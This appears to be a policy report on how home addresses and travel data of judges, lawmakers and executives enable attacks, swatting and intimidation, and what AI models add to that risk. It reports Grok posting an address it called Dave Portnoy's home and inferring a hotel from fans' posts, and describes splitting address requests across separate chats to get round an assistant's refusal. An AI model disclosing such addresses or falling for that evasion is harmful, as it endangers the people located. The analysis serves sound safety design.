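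| Federal judges, prosecutors, court staff and courts | Average of 3,810 a year in the seven years after Donald Trump's first campaign, against 1,180 in the decade before it | Threats and hostile communications |
| People under Secret Service protection | About 10,000 cases from January to October 2026 | Threat cases of all kinds |

Many of the cases in these counts involve no threat, let alone an attack. The Capitol Police open a case when something looks concerning, which can include a disturbing message that breaks no law. The prosecutors who specialize in threats to Congress consulted on 875 cases in 2025, about 6% of the total.

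The count for Congress rose by 58% in a year, but some of the increase may come from better reporting. The Capitol Police opened a round-the-clock center for reports in 2024 and say their outreach is bringing in more of them. The U.S. Capitol Police's *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2024* (2025) also described the count as "concerning statements and direct threats", while the newer description adds behavior and the Capitol complex. These changes less easily explain the longer rise, since the same office handled 3,939 cases in 2017.

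Neither of the accounts that report the 57% rise for judges gives the starting number. Mother Jones credits the figure to the US Marshals Service, which protects federal judges. The Associated Press, in Boston 25 News' *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports*, attributes it to a March 2026 report by the agency that administers the courts. The Marshals counted somewhat more than 500 threats against federal judges in fiscal 2025. Reuters's average is several times larger because it also includes hostile messages and covers prosecutors and court staff.

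These numbers don't measure how many people are looking for an official's home. Political Wire's *Elected Officials Report Surge in Death Threats* (2026) quotes a New York Times investigation that found thousands of violent threats against elected officials from 2024 to August 2026, arriving in mailboxes, offices, voicemail and texts. Leaving a threatening voicemail takes only an office phone number. Attackers don't always need a home address either. Axios' *Threats against members of Congress skyrocketed in 2025* (2026) mentions two attacks from one week in January 2026, when a man sprayed Representative Ilhan Omar with liquid from a syringe at a town hall and someone punched Representative Maxwell Frost at a film festival. The gunman who killed the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024 waited outside a hotel.

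Threats do harm even when no attack follows, and more harm when they show that the sender knows where someone lives. One federal judge built a safe room after somebody posted the floor plan of the judge's house online, and no longer leaves home at the same time or by the same route every day. Another, afraid for their family, spent nearly an hour considering a different ruling before deciding as the law required. A count of attacks would miss these effects. Both judges spoke anonymously for studies that interviewed a few dozen judges each, so their accounts can't show how common such fear is.

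### Attackers who have used chatbots

The Justice Department's description of Boelter's methods mentions no chatbot, but other attackers have used one. The student charged with the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University had asked ChatGPT when a campus building was busiest. Las Vegas police said that the soldier who blew up a truck outside a Trump hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. These questions were about a place and a weapon. Someone hoping to avoid a crowd might also ask when a building is busiest.

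A stalking prosecution involving ChatGPT is closer to the subject because it involved particular victims, but the allegation is that the chatbot encouraged the stalker, not that it told him where to find someone. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case in which an AI assistant helped an attacker locate a politician, judge or executive.

That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Chat histories are private until investigators obtain them, and Jockisch's complaint about police and data brokers could apply to chatbots too. Details also come out slowly. Some facts about the Hortmans' deaths became public only when Boelter pleaded guilty, nearly a year after he killed them.

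### What an assistant would have changed

An assistant could hardly have saved Boelter much money. Some of the sites he listed were free. At the 95 cents a record that Sherman found in 2023, 45 records would have cost about $43, surely far less than he spent on guns and a disguise.

An AI assistant might have saved Boelter some time. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, human experts took 18 minutes to profile one person and the search agent took 5.3. At those rates, profiling 45 people would take the experts 13.5 hours and the agent about four. The comparison is rough, because those profiles contained much more than an address and Boelter was not an expert. But he planned for months, so saving nine or ten hours wouldn't have mattered much.

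He had dozens of names and reached four homes before police caught up with him. The driving, an absent lawmaker and the arrival of officers limited how many people he could attack that night, and a longer list would not have changed that. If a chatbot had refused to help him, he would have gone back to sites he already knew. Chatbots seem to add little risk when the attacker is this patient and the people he is looking for are this widely listed.

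Boelter's case is hard to generalize from because he carried out his attack. A record of completed attacks leaves out people who began a list of addresses and lost interest, so it can't show how many the tedium stopped. The Capitol Police handled nearly 15,000 cases in 2025, and very few of them led to an attack. Most of the people behind those cases probably never intended one. But if a readily available address would turn even one case in a thousand into an attack, that would be about 15 attacks a year. That rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one.

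An assistant might also have spared Boelter some of his surveillance by comparing the listed addresses with other sources, as Grok did in Futurism's test. Checking in person whether an address is current is slow and gives the neighbors a chance to notice a strange car.

### Why a list adds more

The argument that the added risk is small is weakest for lists of addresses. Boelter hurt nobody at Bahner's home or at Rest's. With only one of those addresses, he would have had to give up or come back another night, but because he had others, he drove on to the Hortmans'. A list helps an attacker who can't be sure that anyone will be home. Boelter's list also made the police's work harder, because after the first shooting they had to guess which of dozens of lawmakers were in danger.

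Compiling lists is also the task where an assistant saves the most work. The nine or ten hours that hardly mattered to Boelter might stop someone less patient.

A chatbot has one advantage over the websites in the notebook, because a user who asks it for everything at once reveals the whole list, while one who spreads searches over eleven sites shows each site only part of it. Data brokers also sell to people they haven't vetted, according to The Record. A request for the home addresses of 45 officials, nearly all from one party, would be a warning even if the user never mentioned violence. Boelter might well not have mentioned it, since investigators found many notebooks of plans but no political manifesto. An assistant that refused such a request would inconvenience very few honest users.

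A determined user could get around this by asking for one name at a time in separate conversations, though that would bring back some of the tedium. An assistant that looks only at the current chat would miss the pattern, but the company that runs it might still see the requests together.

In June 2025, a chatbot could have given Boelter little information beyond what his eleven people-search sites provided. That will change if legislatures make those sites remove officials' addresses but an assistant can still work out an address from old deeds, archived pages and relatives' profiles.

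## Swatting of officials and pizza deliveries to judges

Vance Boelter drove to four officials' homes in one night, but other people have used officials' home addresses without going near them. Around Christmas 2023, an online group led by a Romanian, Thomasz Szabo, targeted the homes of dozens of American officials with false reports of murders and kidnappings. In early 2025, federal judges in several states began getting pizzas they hadn't ordered, some ordered in the name of another judge's murdered son.

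### The Szabo and Radovanovic case

In August 2024 US prosecutors announced charges against Szabo, then 26, and Nemanja Radovanovic, a 21-year-old from Serbia. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia's *Two Foreign Nationals Charged in Swatting Conspiracy Targeting Lawmakers* describes a conspiracy that ran from December 2020 or earlier until January 2024 and targeted 61 officials and 40 private citizens with swatting. The charges also covered bomb threats against four businesses, four religious institutions and a university.

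Most of the calls came between December 24, 2023 and January 9, 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's June 2025 *Romanian Citizen Pleads Guilty to ‘Swatting’ Numerous Members of Congress* gives minimum figures for that period.

| Targets | At least |
|---|---|
| Current or former state officials, or their relatives | 27 |
| Members of Congress, or their relatives | 25 |
| Current or former senior federal law enforcement officials | 13 |
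| Current or former senior executive branch officials | 6 |

The group also targeted federal judges and journalists. The department's total of more than 75 public officials is higher than the 61 in the charges, perhaps because it includes some relatives. In Georgia alone that December, hoax calls targeted the homes of the lieutenant governor, a member of Congress and at least four state senators, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

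Szabo wanted victims from both parties because, as he told Radovanovic, "we are not on any side". Prosecutors thought he and his followers made hoax calls largely for entertainment, since they could often watch the effects. One member boasted to Szabo of more than 25 swattings in a day.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Indictment*, the group first obtained victims' personal details, including home addresses, and then made the false reports. Radovanovic said that he didn't find the addresses himself and that a third person supplied them, according to a Secret Service agent's sworn statement, *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint* (Epps, 2024). That person, a juvenile, admitted choosing the victims. The documents don't identify the source of the addresses or mention an AI assistant. They do show that one person who is good at finding addresses can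 supply them for someone else to use. Epps traced hundreds of calls to about 170 police and government numbers in roughly 17 days.

The indictment alleges that within three days Radovanovic made false reports about the homes of one House member and three of the member's relatives. He allegedly targeted several officials more than once, as well as a local police officer who had spoken to the media about the harm swatting does.

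Some of the addresses were wrong. In two calls the address was a victim's former home, in one it was a house next to a senator's, and in another it was a house next to a representative's former home. In one of these cases, a caller gave the victim's current address in a second call the same day.

Szabo pleaded guilty on June 2, 2025 to conspiracy and to making threats involving explosives. *Romanian man sentenced to prison for swatting spree* (Kunzelman, Associated Press, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced him in April 2026 to four years in prison and three years of supervised release. He gets credit for about 20 months already served, according to Newsday. Radovanovic's case was still unresolved then, and there appears to be no public sign that this had changed by December 2026. The U.S. Secret Service has a wanted notice for him, titled *Nemanja Radovanovic*. Epps reports that Radovanovic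 admitted to swatting officials, but no court has convicted him.

Alan Filion, a Californian associate of Szabo's, was sentenced to four years in prison in a separate case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree* attributes more than 375 swatting and threat calls to him between August 2022 and January 2024. He advertised swatting for a fee, so a customer who had a target's address didn't have to make the call.

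### What happens at the house

In January 2025 Judge John Coughenour of Washington state blocked President Trump's order ending birthright citizenship. Soon afterwards about five sheriff's deputies with rifles came to his door and asked to see his wife, because somebody had reported that he had murdered her. A false bomb report followed the next day. Coughenour described the deputies' visit in CBS News' *Federal judges who've ruled against Trump administration denounce threats* (2026).

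Nobody was hurt, and the officers soon realized that both reports were false. But Coughenour said afterward, "I have armed myself," according to NBC News' *Judges who ruled against Trump*. His reaction is understandable, but it could make another hoax more dangerous, because officers expecting a murderer might meet a frightened man holding a weapon. An article republished by the office of Rep. Kustoff, who has proposed a federal law against such calls, mentions the same danger to police.

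Some of Filion's calls led officers to enter homes with their guns drawn and detain the people inside. According to the indictment in the Szabo case, a car crash caused serious injuries on December 27, 2023, while police were responding to a false report about the home of a former senior federal law enforcement official. Another call brought an armored vehicle to the home of a member of Congress.

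Swatting has also killed people. In December 2017 a police officer in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch, 28, at his front door after a man in Los Angeles falsely reported a killing and hostages there. The call came out of a quarrel between video-game players that didn't involve Finch. The intended target had given out an address where he no longer lived. The caller was later sentenced to 20 years in prison. Neither Finch nor the target was a public figure, but a politician's outdated address carries the same risk.

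### How often swatting happens

Nobody has a reliable count of swattings in the United States. Kevin Kolbye, a former FBI agent, estimated that they rose from 400 in 2011 to more than 1,000 in 2019, according to Fox News, but they were not officially tracked at the time. The FBI started a national database in May 2023. ABC News' *FBI creates a national database to track swatting* gave an early count of 129 incidents, and the total had passed 300 by September. The Center Square's *FBI Won’t Provide Number of Swatting Call Incidents for 2024* (2025) reported that the bureau then declined to release its 2024 figure.

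Even a published total would depend on local police recognizing hoaxes as swatting and reporting them. At his average rate, Filion would have made about 110 calls from May to September 2023, equal to roughly a third of what the FBI recorded in those months. Either a few people make a large share of the calls, or many calls never reach the database, or both.

Surveys can't easily fill the gap. APCO International, an association for emergency communications workers, received 766 responses to a swatting survey that closed in January 2026. Call centers that had dealt with swatting may have been more likely to respond, so the responses can't simply be scaled up to the whole country.

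The available totals also don't separate officials' homes from schools, hospitals and other targets. The information on officials comes mostly from individual accounts. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, for example, has reported at least eight swattings, according to PolitiFact.

### Pizzas for judges

The deliveries to judges' homes were much less dangerous in themselves. Hawkins reported in The Washington Post in May 2025 that they had begun in February and that judges thought there might have been hundreds, in at least seven states. The US Marshals Service gave Judge Esther Salas a lower figure of more than 100 since 2024, most of them in 2025, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

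Many of the pizza deliveries went to judges who were hearing lawsuits against the Trump administration's policies. Supreme Court justices and judges' children were also reported targets, according to a letter from Senator Dick Durbin published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to The Florida Bar's *Judges grapple with surge in online threats, doxing, and harassment*, more than 20 of the orders were in the name of Daniel Anderl, the son of Judge Esther Salas, whom a lawyer shot dead in 2020 in an attack aimed at his mother.

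Judge John McConnell of Rhode Island, who had blocked parts of a freeze on federal funding, received one of those orders. Slater (2026) recounts in The Washington Post that he recognized the name and called Salas, who hadn't yet heard from any other judge about the deliveries in her son's name. After a television station picked up an article in which Judge Robert Lasnik of Washington state criticized attacks on judges, someone sent pizzas in Anderl's name to his home and to those of his two adult children, who live in different cities. He took this to mean that the sender knew where he and his children lived, and that they could end up dead as Anderl had.

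Other judges saw the deliveries similarly. Marcia Morales Howard, a chief judge in Florida, called them an intimidation tactic that lets a judge know the sender has the judge's address, or a daughter's. Salas called them "psychological warfare" in an interview with CBS News. She said the pizzas went first to judges and then to their children, and that orders later began to carry the name of her murdered son. Orders in his name to judges in several states don't fit the explanation of a mistake or a prank, though a single pizza could be either.

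In 2025 the Marshals said only that they were looking into all the deliveries and taking appropriate steps. Their director, Gadyaces Serralta, told The Washington Times (2026) in March that the investigation was still open, that the FBI and CIA had helped, and that he was satisfied with its progress. Three people told NBC News that the Marshals suspected foreign involvement in some deliveries. No arrest appears to have been announced as of December 2026. Salas has complained that the Justice Department's leaders haven't publicly promised to prosecute whoever is responsible.

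It is also unclear whether the deliveries have stopped. In May 2026 Judge Jacqueline Nguyen said that some judges were receiving harassing packages at home, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Report Increased Security Needs Due to Rising Threats* (2026). She may have been describing new deliveries or the earlier ones.

### Why the street address matters most

A person needs a street address, not just the name of a town, to send police or a pizza to someone's home. An office address is of little use. A courthouse has guards, and a judge's colleagues can quickly confirm that a report of a murder is false. A pizza sent there wouldn't show that the sender knows where the judge lives.

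An assistant can therefore tell a voter which town a senator lives in, or give the senator's office address, with little added risk of this kind. Knowing the town could still help someone pick out the senator from a list of namesakes on a people-search site. Office addresses can also be used for bomb threats, like those Szabo's group made against churches, businesses and government buildings, but the public needs to be able to find those places.

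McConnell's courthouse received about 400 threatening calls and emails, and the Marshals considered at least six threats credible. One of the six was a request on the dark web for his home address, according to Mint's *Federal judge reveals chilling threats and intimidation after blocking Trump policy*. Whoever posted it apparently didn't have the address and hoped a stranger would provide it. A chatbot could provide it without anyone else seeing the request.

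An assistant's help also matters more when the attacker acts from a distance. Saving time on research would have made little difference to Boelter, because travel limited how many homes he could reach. A swatter doesn't travel, so for one willing to make 25 calls in a day, the supply of correct addresses may well be what limits the harm. At the speeds Chen and colleagues measured, human experts would need seven and a half hours to profile 25 people, while the researchers' search agent would need a little over two. By this rough estimate, the agent would save most of a working day for each day of calls.

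A swatting caller also takes less risk than a gunman, who may be shot or caught at the scene. Szabo was in Romania and stayed there for more than ten months after Secret Service agents first questioned him. People who swat for amusement, at little risk to themselves, may also be less determined than someone who has planned a murder. If so, a chatbot's refusal would stop more of them, though not a caller whose associate supplies the addresses, as Radovanovic says his did.

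Officials' relatives are harder to protect than the officials themselves. Whoever sent the pizzas to Lasnik's family had found three homes in different cities and connected them to one judge. An assistant that recognized Lasnik's name and refused to give his address might still answer a question about one of his children, who would look like any other private person unless the user mentioned their father.

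## The ElonJet account and the tracking of travel

In June 2020 Jack Sweeney, a high-school student in Florida, set up a Twitter account that posted where Elon Musk's private jet took off and landed. A program wrote the posts from public flight data. By 2022 the account, @ElonJet, had more than half a million followers, according to Observer's *The Fight Over Tracking Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and Other Private Jets* (2026). At one point Sweeney ran more than 30 such accounts, which followed the aircraft of other rich and famous people.

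Musk privately offered Sweeney $5,000 to delete the account. Sweeney asked for $50,000, and they never agreed on a price. After buying Twitter in October 2022, Musk said his commitment to free speech extended even to leaving ElonJet up, although he called it a direct risk to his safety. He banned it in mid-December, about five weeks after making that statement.

### From a radio signal to a name

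Under a system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft determines its position by satellite and broadcasts it by radio, along with its altitude and speed. US rules require ADS-B in designated areas. Each aircraft also transmits its own code, called an International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) address. The signal isn't encrypted, and the US Federal Aviation Administration acknowledges in *ADS-B Privacy* that anyone with a receiver can therefore identify a particular aircraft and follow it in real time.

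A single receiver picks up only the aircraft within its range, so websites such as ADS-B Exchange and Flightradar24 combine signals from volunteers' receivers around the world into a map.

Trackers then have to link the code to a person. A speaker in Aviation Week's *How FAA Is Reshaping The Privacy Landscape For Aircraft Owners* says the code is easy to convert into a registration number. The public registry lists an owner for each number, but the owner of a celebrity's jet may be a company with an uninformative name. Sweeney says in *Thoughts on FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 and Data Privacy* that trackers mostly learn who uses a jet from the press and similar sources, not by searching the registry. Once somebody has made the link, a program can watch for the code and post every takeoff and landing with no further research.

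An account like ElonJet shows where an aircraft is, but its owner may not be on board. Sweeney says he tracks the jet "regardless of who's on it". If an assistant reads that the jet has landed and tells a user that the owner is in town, it is guessing and may be wrong.

### The incident in Los Angeles

ElonJet showed Musk's plane landing in Los Angeles on December 12, 2022. Two days later Musk wrote that a "crazy stalker" had followed a car carrying his young son the night before, thinking Musk was inside, and had blocked the car and climbed onto its hood. He said he would take legal action against Sweeney. He also posted a video of a man and the man's license plate, and asked whether anyone recognized him.

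The police gave a different account, reported by CNN's Passantino in *Elon Musk's security team sought for questioning*. The confrontation happened roughly 24 hours after the landing and 25 miles from the airport. Officers in South Pasadena treated a 29-year-old man from Connecticut as the victim. He told them he had parked to use his phone when another driver blocked his way, accused him of following on the freeway, and later hit him with the car. Police believed the other driver was a member of Musk's security team.

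The Washington Post reported that police saw no link to ElonJet, according to AllSides' *Musk blamed a Twitter account for an alleged stalker* (2022). A man who told the Post he was the person in Musk's video said he had been making deliveries in the area. But he also made bizarre claims about Musk and the mother of two of Musk's children, so he may have had some interest in the family. Even so, he couldn't have learned which car to follow from a day-old landing at an airport 25 miles away.

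### The suspensions and X's rule

Twitter suspended ElonJet on December 14 and published a new rule against sharing live locations. The next day it suspended reporters from CNN, The New York Times, The Washington Post and other news organizations. According to *Elon Musk reinstates suspended journalists as rift deepens* (Anderson and O'Brien, 2022), Musk accused them of posting "assassination coordinates" but offered no evidence. Some of the reporters had linked to the tracker or written about it. Matt Binder of Mashable said he had shared no location data or links to trackers, only a screenshot of a police statement about the incident.

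In a poll Musk ran on the site, 58.7% of respondents voted to restore the accounts immediately, and most of the accounts were back by December 17. Steve Herman of Voice of America still couldn't post, because he refused to delete three tweets that the company said had shared Musk's whereabouts. An assistant could make a similar mistake by refusing to explain what ElonJet was or why Musk banned it, even though the explanation wouldn't reveal where he is now.

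X's Slovak-titled help page, *Politika v oblasti súkromných informácií a médií* (2022), preserves the December 2022 rule. The rule defined "live" as real-time or same-day information where the person might still be at the place named. It banned posting travel routes, physical locations, or links to other sites that showed them, even when the information was public. Accounts dedicated to sharing someone's live location faced automatic suspension.

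The rule made exceptions for humanitarian help in a crisis and for public engagement events. TRT World's *Elon Musk says Twitter suspended accounts of journalists for 'doxxing'* reported that users could say, for example, that someone was at a concert. The rule also allowed users to post publicly available locations once a "reasonable time" had passed and the person was no longer at risk. Sweeney used this exception on December 22, when he launched @ElonJetNextDay, which posts Musk's flights 24 hours late. Musk never filed the threatened lawsuit, according to Observer.

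X, as Twitter is now called, has since rewritten the rule. The current version, X's *Private Content* (2024), bans home addresses and identifying details of "locations that are considered private", but lets users share information that is publicly available elsewhere if they do so without abuse. It doesn't mention live locations, delays or public events. Its wording might permit a live post about a jet landing at a public airport. But in August 2026 Observer still described X as prohibiting real-time locations, so the company may ban more than its written policy does.

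X's wording on home addresses is clearer. The company warns that it may act against someone who posts a home address, even if the address is public elsewhere, because of the potential for physical harm. The user could lose the post or the account. Twenty months after the date on that rule, Grok posted on X an address that it described as Dave Portnoy's home.

In October 2024 Meta suspended Sweeney's jet-tracking accounts on Instagram and Threads, citing a risk of physical harm to individuals. He still posts on the social network Bluesky and runs his own tracking site. He lost much of his audience because of the platforms' bans, but the flights are still public.

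### The dispute over tracking

In December 2023 lawyers for Taylor Swift demanded that Sweeney stop publishing information about her location. Their letter said he was giving people with violent intentions "a roadmap to carry out their plans", Newsday reported. Swift has had stalkers, and her spokesperson said the stalkers' timing suggested a connection to Sweeney's accounts. The spokesperson didn't answer when asked whether any stalker had waited at an airport or used a landing to work out where she would go next. Sweeney replied that owners should expect people to track their jets, because the information is public.

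His reply is the same "already public" argument made about home addresses, and it has the same weakness, because few people would watch a map all day to see whether Swift's jet moved.

There are better reasons to track private jets. They emit far more per passenger than ordinary flights, and some of their owners campaign on environmental issues. In 2016 Leonardo DiCaprio drew criticism for flying 8,000 miles by private jet to accept a "green award". Sweeney told NBC News that flights can also reveal parts of a chief executive's work and possible business partnerships. The case for scrutinizing officials' travel is even stronger when taxpayers pay for it. Tom Price resigned as US health secretary in 2017 after Politico reported that he had repeatedly taken charter flights at public expense.

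In a July 2026 letter, four aviation associations told the FAA that private aircraft carry government officials, medical patients and aid workers whom public tracking could endanger (Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, *Implementation of Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024*, 2026). The letter describes the danger in general terms and gives no example of an attack. According to Flying's *FAA to Restrict Access to Aircraft Registration Database*, some people have combined tracking data with the FAA's aircraft registry to send owners anonymous threats and complaints. Sending these depends more on having the owner's mailing address, which the registry supplied, than on knowing the plane's current location.

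As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case in which an attacker used a jet tracker to reach a public figure. The evidence from Musk's case suggests that a tracker was not used, and Swift's representatives haven't published their evidence. Their fear is still reasonable, since a stalker has little reason to reveal how he knew when to arrive.

### The FAA's privacy programs and the 2024 law

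The FAA offers aircraft owners several kinds of privacy protection. FAA's *Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD)* describes a program of the same name, which requires companies that use the agency's data feed to filter participating aircraft out of what they show the public. Another program, Privacy ICAO Address, gives an aircraft a temporary code that the public registry doesn't connect to its owner. Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 also lets private owners ask the agency to withhold their personal details.

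| Measure | What it hides | What others can still see |
|---|---|---|
| LADD | The aircraft's flights in the FAA's feed and on participating websites | Signals that volunteers receive directly |
| PIA | The link between the broadcast code and the registered owner | The position of an aircraft with an unfamiliar code |
| Section 803 request | The owner's name and address on FAA websites | The flight, and any owner whom the press has already named |

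To use a Privacy ICAO Address (PIA), a temporary aircraft code, owners have to reprogram the aircraft's transmitter and arrange a special call sign. They can use the code only in airspace that the United States manages, which rules out a flight from New York to London. In December 2024 the FAA began letting owners request a new code every 20 days and exempted the records from freedom-of-information requests, according to AIN's *FAA Updates ADS-B Privacy ICAO Address Program* (2024).

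The aviation industry and flight trackers disagree about whether LADD and PIA work. In the National Business Aviation Association's *Ensuring Effective FAA Data Protections* (2026), an official of the association says they "absolutely work for operators who take their tracking seriously". Sweeney says so few owners use PIA that those who do are easier to notice. He kept tracking Musk after Musk started using temporary codes in 2022. The official and Sweeney could both be right, because the programs may protect an owner whom hardly anyone is looking for but fail one whom thousands of hobbyists follow.

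Sweeney said in 2024 that he and other enthusiasts identified aircraft by hand, without AI, but he expected that machine learning would one day be able to recognize a disguised aircraft by how it flies. If he is right, an AI agent could identify an aircraft that its owner had tried to hide, which would add more risk than repeating what a tracking site already shows.

The 2024 law has taken effect slowly. Owners have been able to file requests since March 28, 2025, according to FAA (2025). A few days later the agency published *Request for Comment to Withhold Certain Aircraft Registration Information from Public Dissemination* (2025), asking what it should withhold and whether to withhold it for all private owners without waiting for requests. It received more than 200 comments. The law's deadline for establishing a procedure passed in May 2026. In late August FAA's *Request to Withhold Aircraft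 Ownership Data* still described the process as being established, although owners could already send in signed requests.

Secrecy also causes problems for the industry that asked for it. NBAA reports that the registry supports $20 billion to $30 billion in aircraft sales a year, and buyers need to check who owns each aircraft. Manufacturers use the registry to send owners safety notices. NBAA suggests copying the rules for driver records, which let insurers and researchers get the data but don't let a stranger with a license plate number get the driver's address.

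### How much a landing gives away

A jet's landing usually reveals what city someone is in, but not where in the city. The confrontation that Musk blamed on ElonJet happened 25 miles from the airport, and a circle with that radius covers nearly 2,000 square miles. Someone who knew only that Musk had landed the day before would have had almost no chance of finding him by driving around.

Flight tracking locates passengers more precisely when they arrive. A tracker shows the takeoff, often hours before the landing, and passengers have to leave the airport by one of a few exits. Small airfields may have only one. A stalker who reached the right exit in time wouldn't need to search the city, so live posts are riskier than one might infer from the distance in Musk's case.

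A landing is more useful to someone who already knows a chief executive's home address, because it suggests that the executive will sleep there that night. A departure suggests that the house is empty, or that the family is there without its usual security. An assistant might refuse to give the address but still answer "Is he back in town yet?" for someone who got the address elsewhere.

### Brian Thompson and announced events

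Early on December 4, 2024, a gunman shot and killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a hotel in midtown Manhattan. Thompson was on his way to his company's annual investor meeting, due to start there later that morning. He lived in Minnesota, about a thousand miles away, so his home address would not have helped anyone find him that day. The federal complaint filed after the killing quotes a notebook that investigators attributed to the man they arrested. In an entry from October, the writer called the investor conference a windfall.

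The company had good reasons to publicize the meeting, since investors need to know when and where they can question its executives. An assistant would be overcautious to withhold the date or the hotel, and anyone could find both on the company's website. The schedule didn't show Thompson's walking route to the hotel or when he would take it. An assistant should be much more reluctant to help work that out, because someone who wants to attend the meeting doesn't need to know.

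After the killing, several health insurers removed their executives' names and photographs from their websites, and another insurer, Centene, moved its investor day online. Removing a photograph makes an executive slightly harder to recognize on the street, though news sites will usually have others. Holding the meeting online protects executives better, and investors can still ask questions, but they can't talk to managers in person.

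Executives have also faced attacks at home. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Withholding home addresses might help prevent an attack like that one, but it would not have protected Thompson.

### Bodyguards' running routes

In October 2024 the French newspaper Le Monde showed that people could track heads of state through their bodyguards. Some of the guards recorded their runs on Strava, a fitness app that lets users share their routes. According to Computing's *World leaders’ locations exposed through Strava running app*, the reporters identified 26 American agents who used Strava, as well as French and Russian ones.

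Le Monde traced the movements of President Emmanuel Macron's guards and worked out that he had spent a weekend in 2021 in Honfleur, a seaside town in Normandy. The trip was private and wasn't on his official agenda, according to ABC News' *Fitness app Strava gives away location of Biden, Trump and other leaders*. Le Monde said it could pinpoint Melania Trump and Jill Biden the same way.

Macron's location could be found by linking a guard's identity to a map of a morning run, even though Macron had published nothing and no guard had posted his name. Publishing the location that weekend would have been unsafe, but publishing it three years later exposed a security failure without putting Macron in danger in Honfleur. However, anyone who had learned the method earlier could have used it on his next private trip.

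Running records can also reveal a routine. Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander accused of a missile attack that killed 23 civilians in Ukraine, was shot dead on one of his regular jogs around a sports complex in Krasnodar, according to *Running Into Open Secrets*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network. He had shared runs on Strava, but it isn't established that his killer used them. Anyone who watched him for a few weeks could have learned the same routine.

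### Which questions about travel are dangerous

Asking where a singer is can be harmless on the night of her concert and dangerous the next morning. An assistant that treated every question about a famous person's travel the same way would either refuse to give a singer's tour dates or help someone find her hotel.

The most important factor in a request about a public figure's travel is whether the person could still be at the location. A user who asks where a senator flew last year is usually interested in money, emissions or influence. A user who asks where the senator has just landed might be a reporter on deadline, but the answer would also help someone who wants to intercept the senator. Future trips should be treated like current ones, because knowing where someone will be on Friday lets an attacker prepare.

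It also matters who chose to reveal the location. The singer's promoter announced the concert, and the venue has guards who expect a crowd. Nobody chose to reveal the hotel that Grok inferred from fans' posts, the weekend whereabouts that a bodyguard's run exposed, or the street that somebody recognizes in the background of a photograph. An assistant can repeat an announcement with little change, but if it has to combine sources to answer, the person has probably not agreed to share the location.

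Naming the city a public figure is visiting is usually safe, especially when the news has already reported the visit, but naming the building isn't, unless the public event takes place there. Even the name of a town can reveal the exact location if the town is small and has only one hotel. Honfleur, the town in the Macron example, has fewer than 10,000 residents. An assistant therefore has to consider how many possible places its answer leaves open.

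Routines are awkward because they consist entirely of past facts but can help predict where someone will be. One flight to Aspen last March is weak evidence of a trip there next March, but ten years of flights there in the same week of March are much stronger evidence. A month of runs that all start at seven from the same gate is also predictive. An assistant that freely answers questions about individual past trips could therefore help someone predict future ones.

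An assistant can often avoid revealing a jet owner's routine by giving totals instead of a dated list of flights. To work out a jet's emissions, it needs every flight in the year, but the user may need only the number of flights, the distance and the estimated tons of carbon dioxide. A dated list could also show that the owner leaves the same airport every Thursday evening. A journalist checking a particular claim may still need the dates, and can get them from the flight-tracking sites.

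### What a delay protects

Sweeney's next-day account shows that most public-interest uses of flight data depend little on speed. The table compares how a 24-hour delay affects different uses of the same data.

| Use of the flight data | Effect of a 24-hour delay |
|---|---|
| Adding up a jet's yearly emissions | None |
| Checking an official's travel at public expense | None |
| Spotting signs of a merger | Reporters lose a day, and traders may lose their advantage |
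| Waiting for the owner at the airport | Nearly always too late |
| Looking for the owner elsewhere in the city | Too late after a short visit, but not during a long stay |
| Learning that the owner travels every Thursday | None |

Politico's reporting on Price would have been just as damaging a day later. DiCaprio's critics didn't need to know his live location. Reporters sometimes need live data, for instance to send a photographer to see who gets off a government plane. But they can watch the tracking sites themselves, so an assistant's refusal would delay them by a few minutes.

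A fixed delay protects people least when they stay in one place. If a chief executive lands on Monday for a week's vacation, a post on Tuesday gives a stalker several days to search. The 2022 wording of X's rule handled this better than a 24-hour delay does, because it depended on whether the person could still be there. A developer could apply the same test by having its assistant report a landing only after the aircraft has left again. The passenger might have stayed behind, but this would cover both the week's vacation and an overnight stop.

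No delay of this kind can make a home address safe, because the address stays accurate until the person moves.

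## The attack on Judge Esther Salas's family and the address laws that followed

On July 19, 2020, a man dressed as a delivery driver came to Judge Esther Salas's house in New Jersey. He shot and killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and critically wounded her husband, Mark. Salas was in the basement and was unhurt. The gunman, Roy Den Hollander, a lawyer who had argued a case before her, had come to kill her. Police found him dead the next day.

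That December, Salas wrote in The New York Times that Den Hollander had put together a file on her life. He had mapped her routes to work and learned which church she attended and who her best friend was. She noted that all of this was legal. *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he found her home address through people-search sites.

New Jersey passed a law in Daniel's name four months after the attack, and Congress passed another in 2022. More than a dozen other states have similar laws. New Jersey's law covers the home address in Den Hollander's file, but not the church, the friend or the drive to work.

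### Daniel's Law, clause by clause

New Jersey has rewritten its statute several times since November 2020. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2026) traces the changes and quotes the current text.

The law protects current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators, along with immediate family who live with them, according to *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025), an order from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes New Jersey. It does not protect legislators, chief executives or singers, unless they are immediate family living with someone in one of those groups, or a judge's adult daughter who lives in another city.

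New Jersey's Daniel's Law protects only two facts, the home address and an unpublished home telephone number. Anyone who receives a notice may not "disclose or redisclose" them on the internet or make them available in some other way. Disclosing includes selling, lending, giving or publishing the details, and also keeping them in a database where others could find them, even if nobody searches for them.

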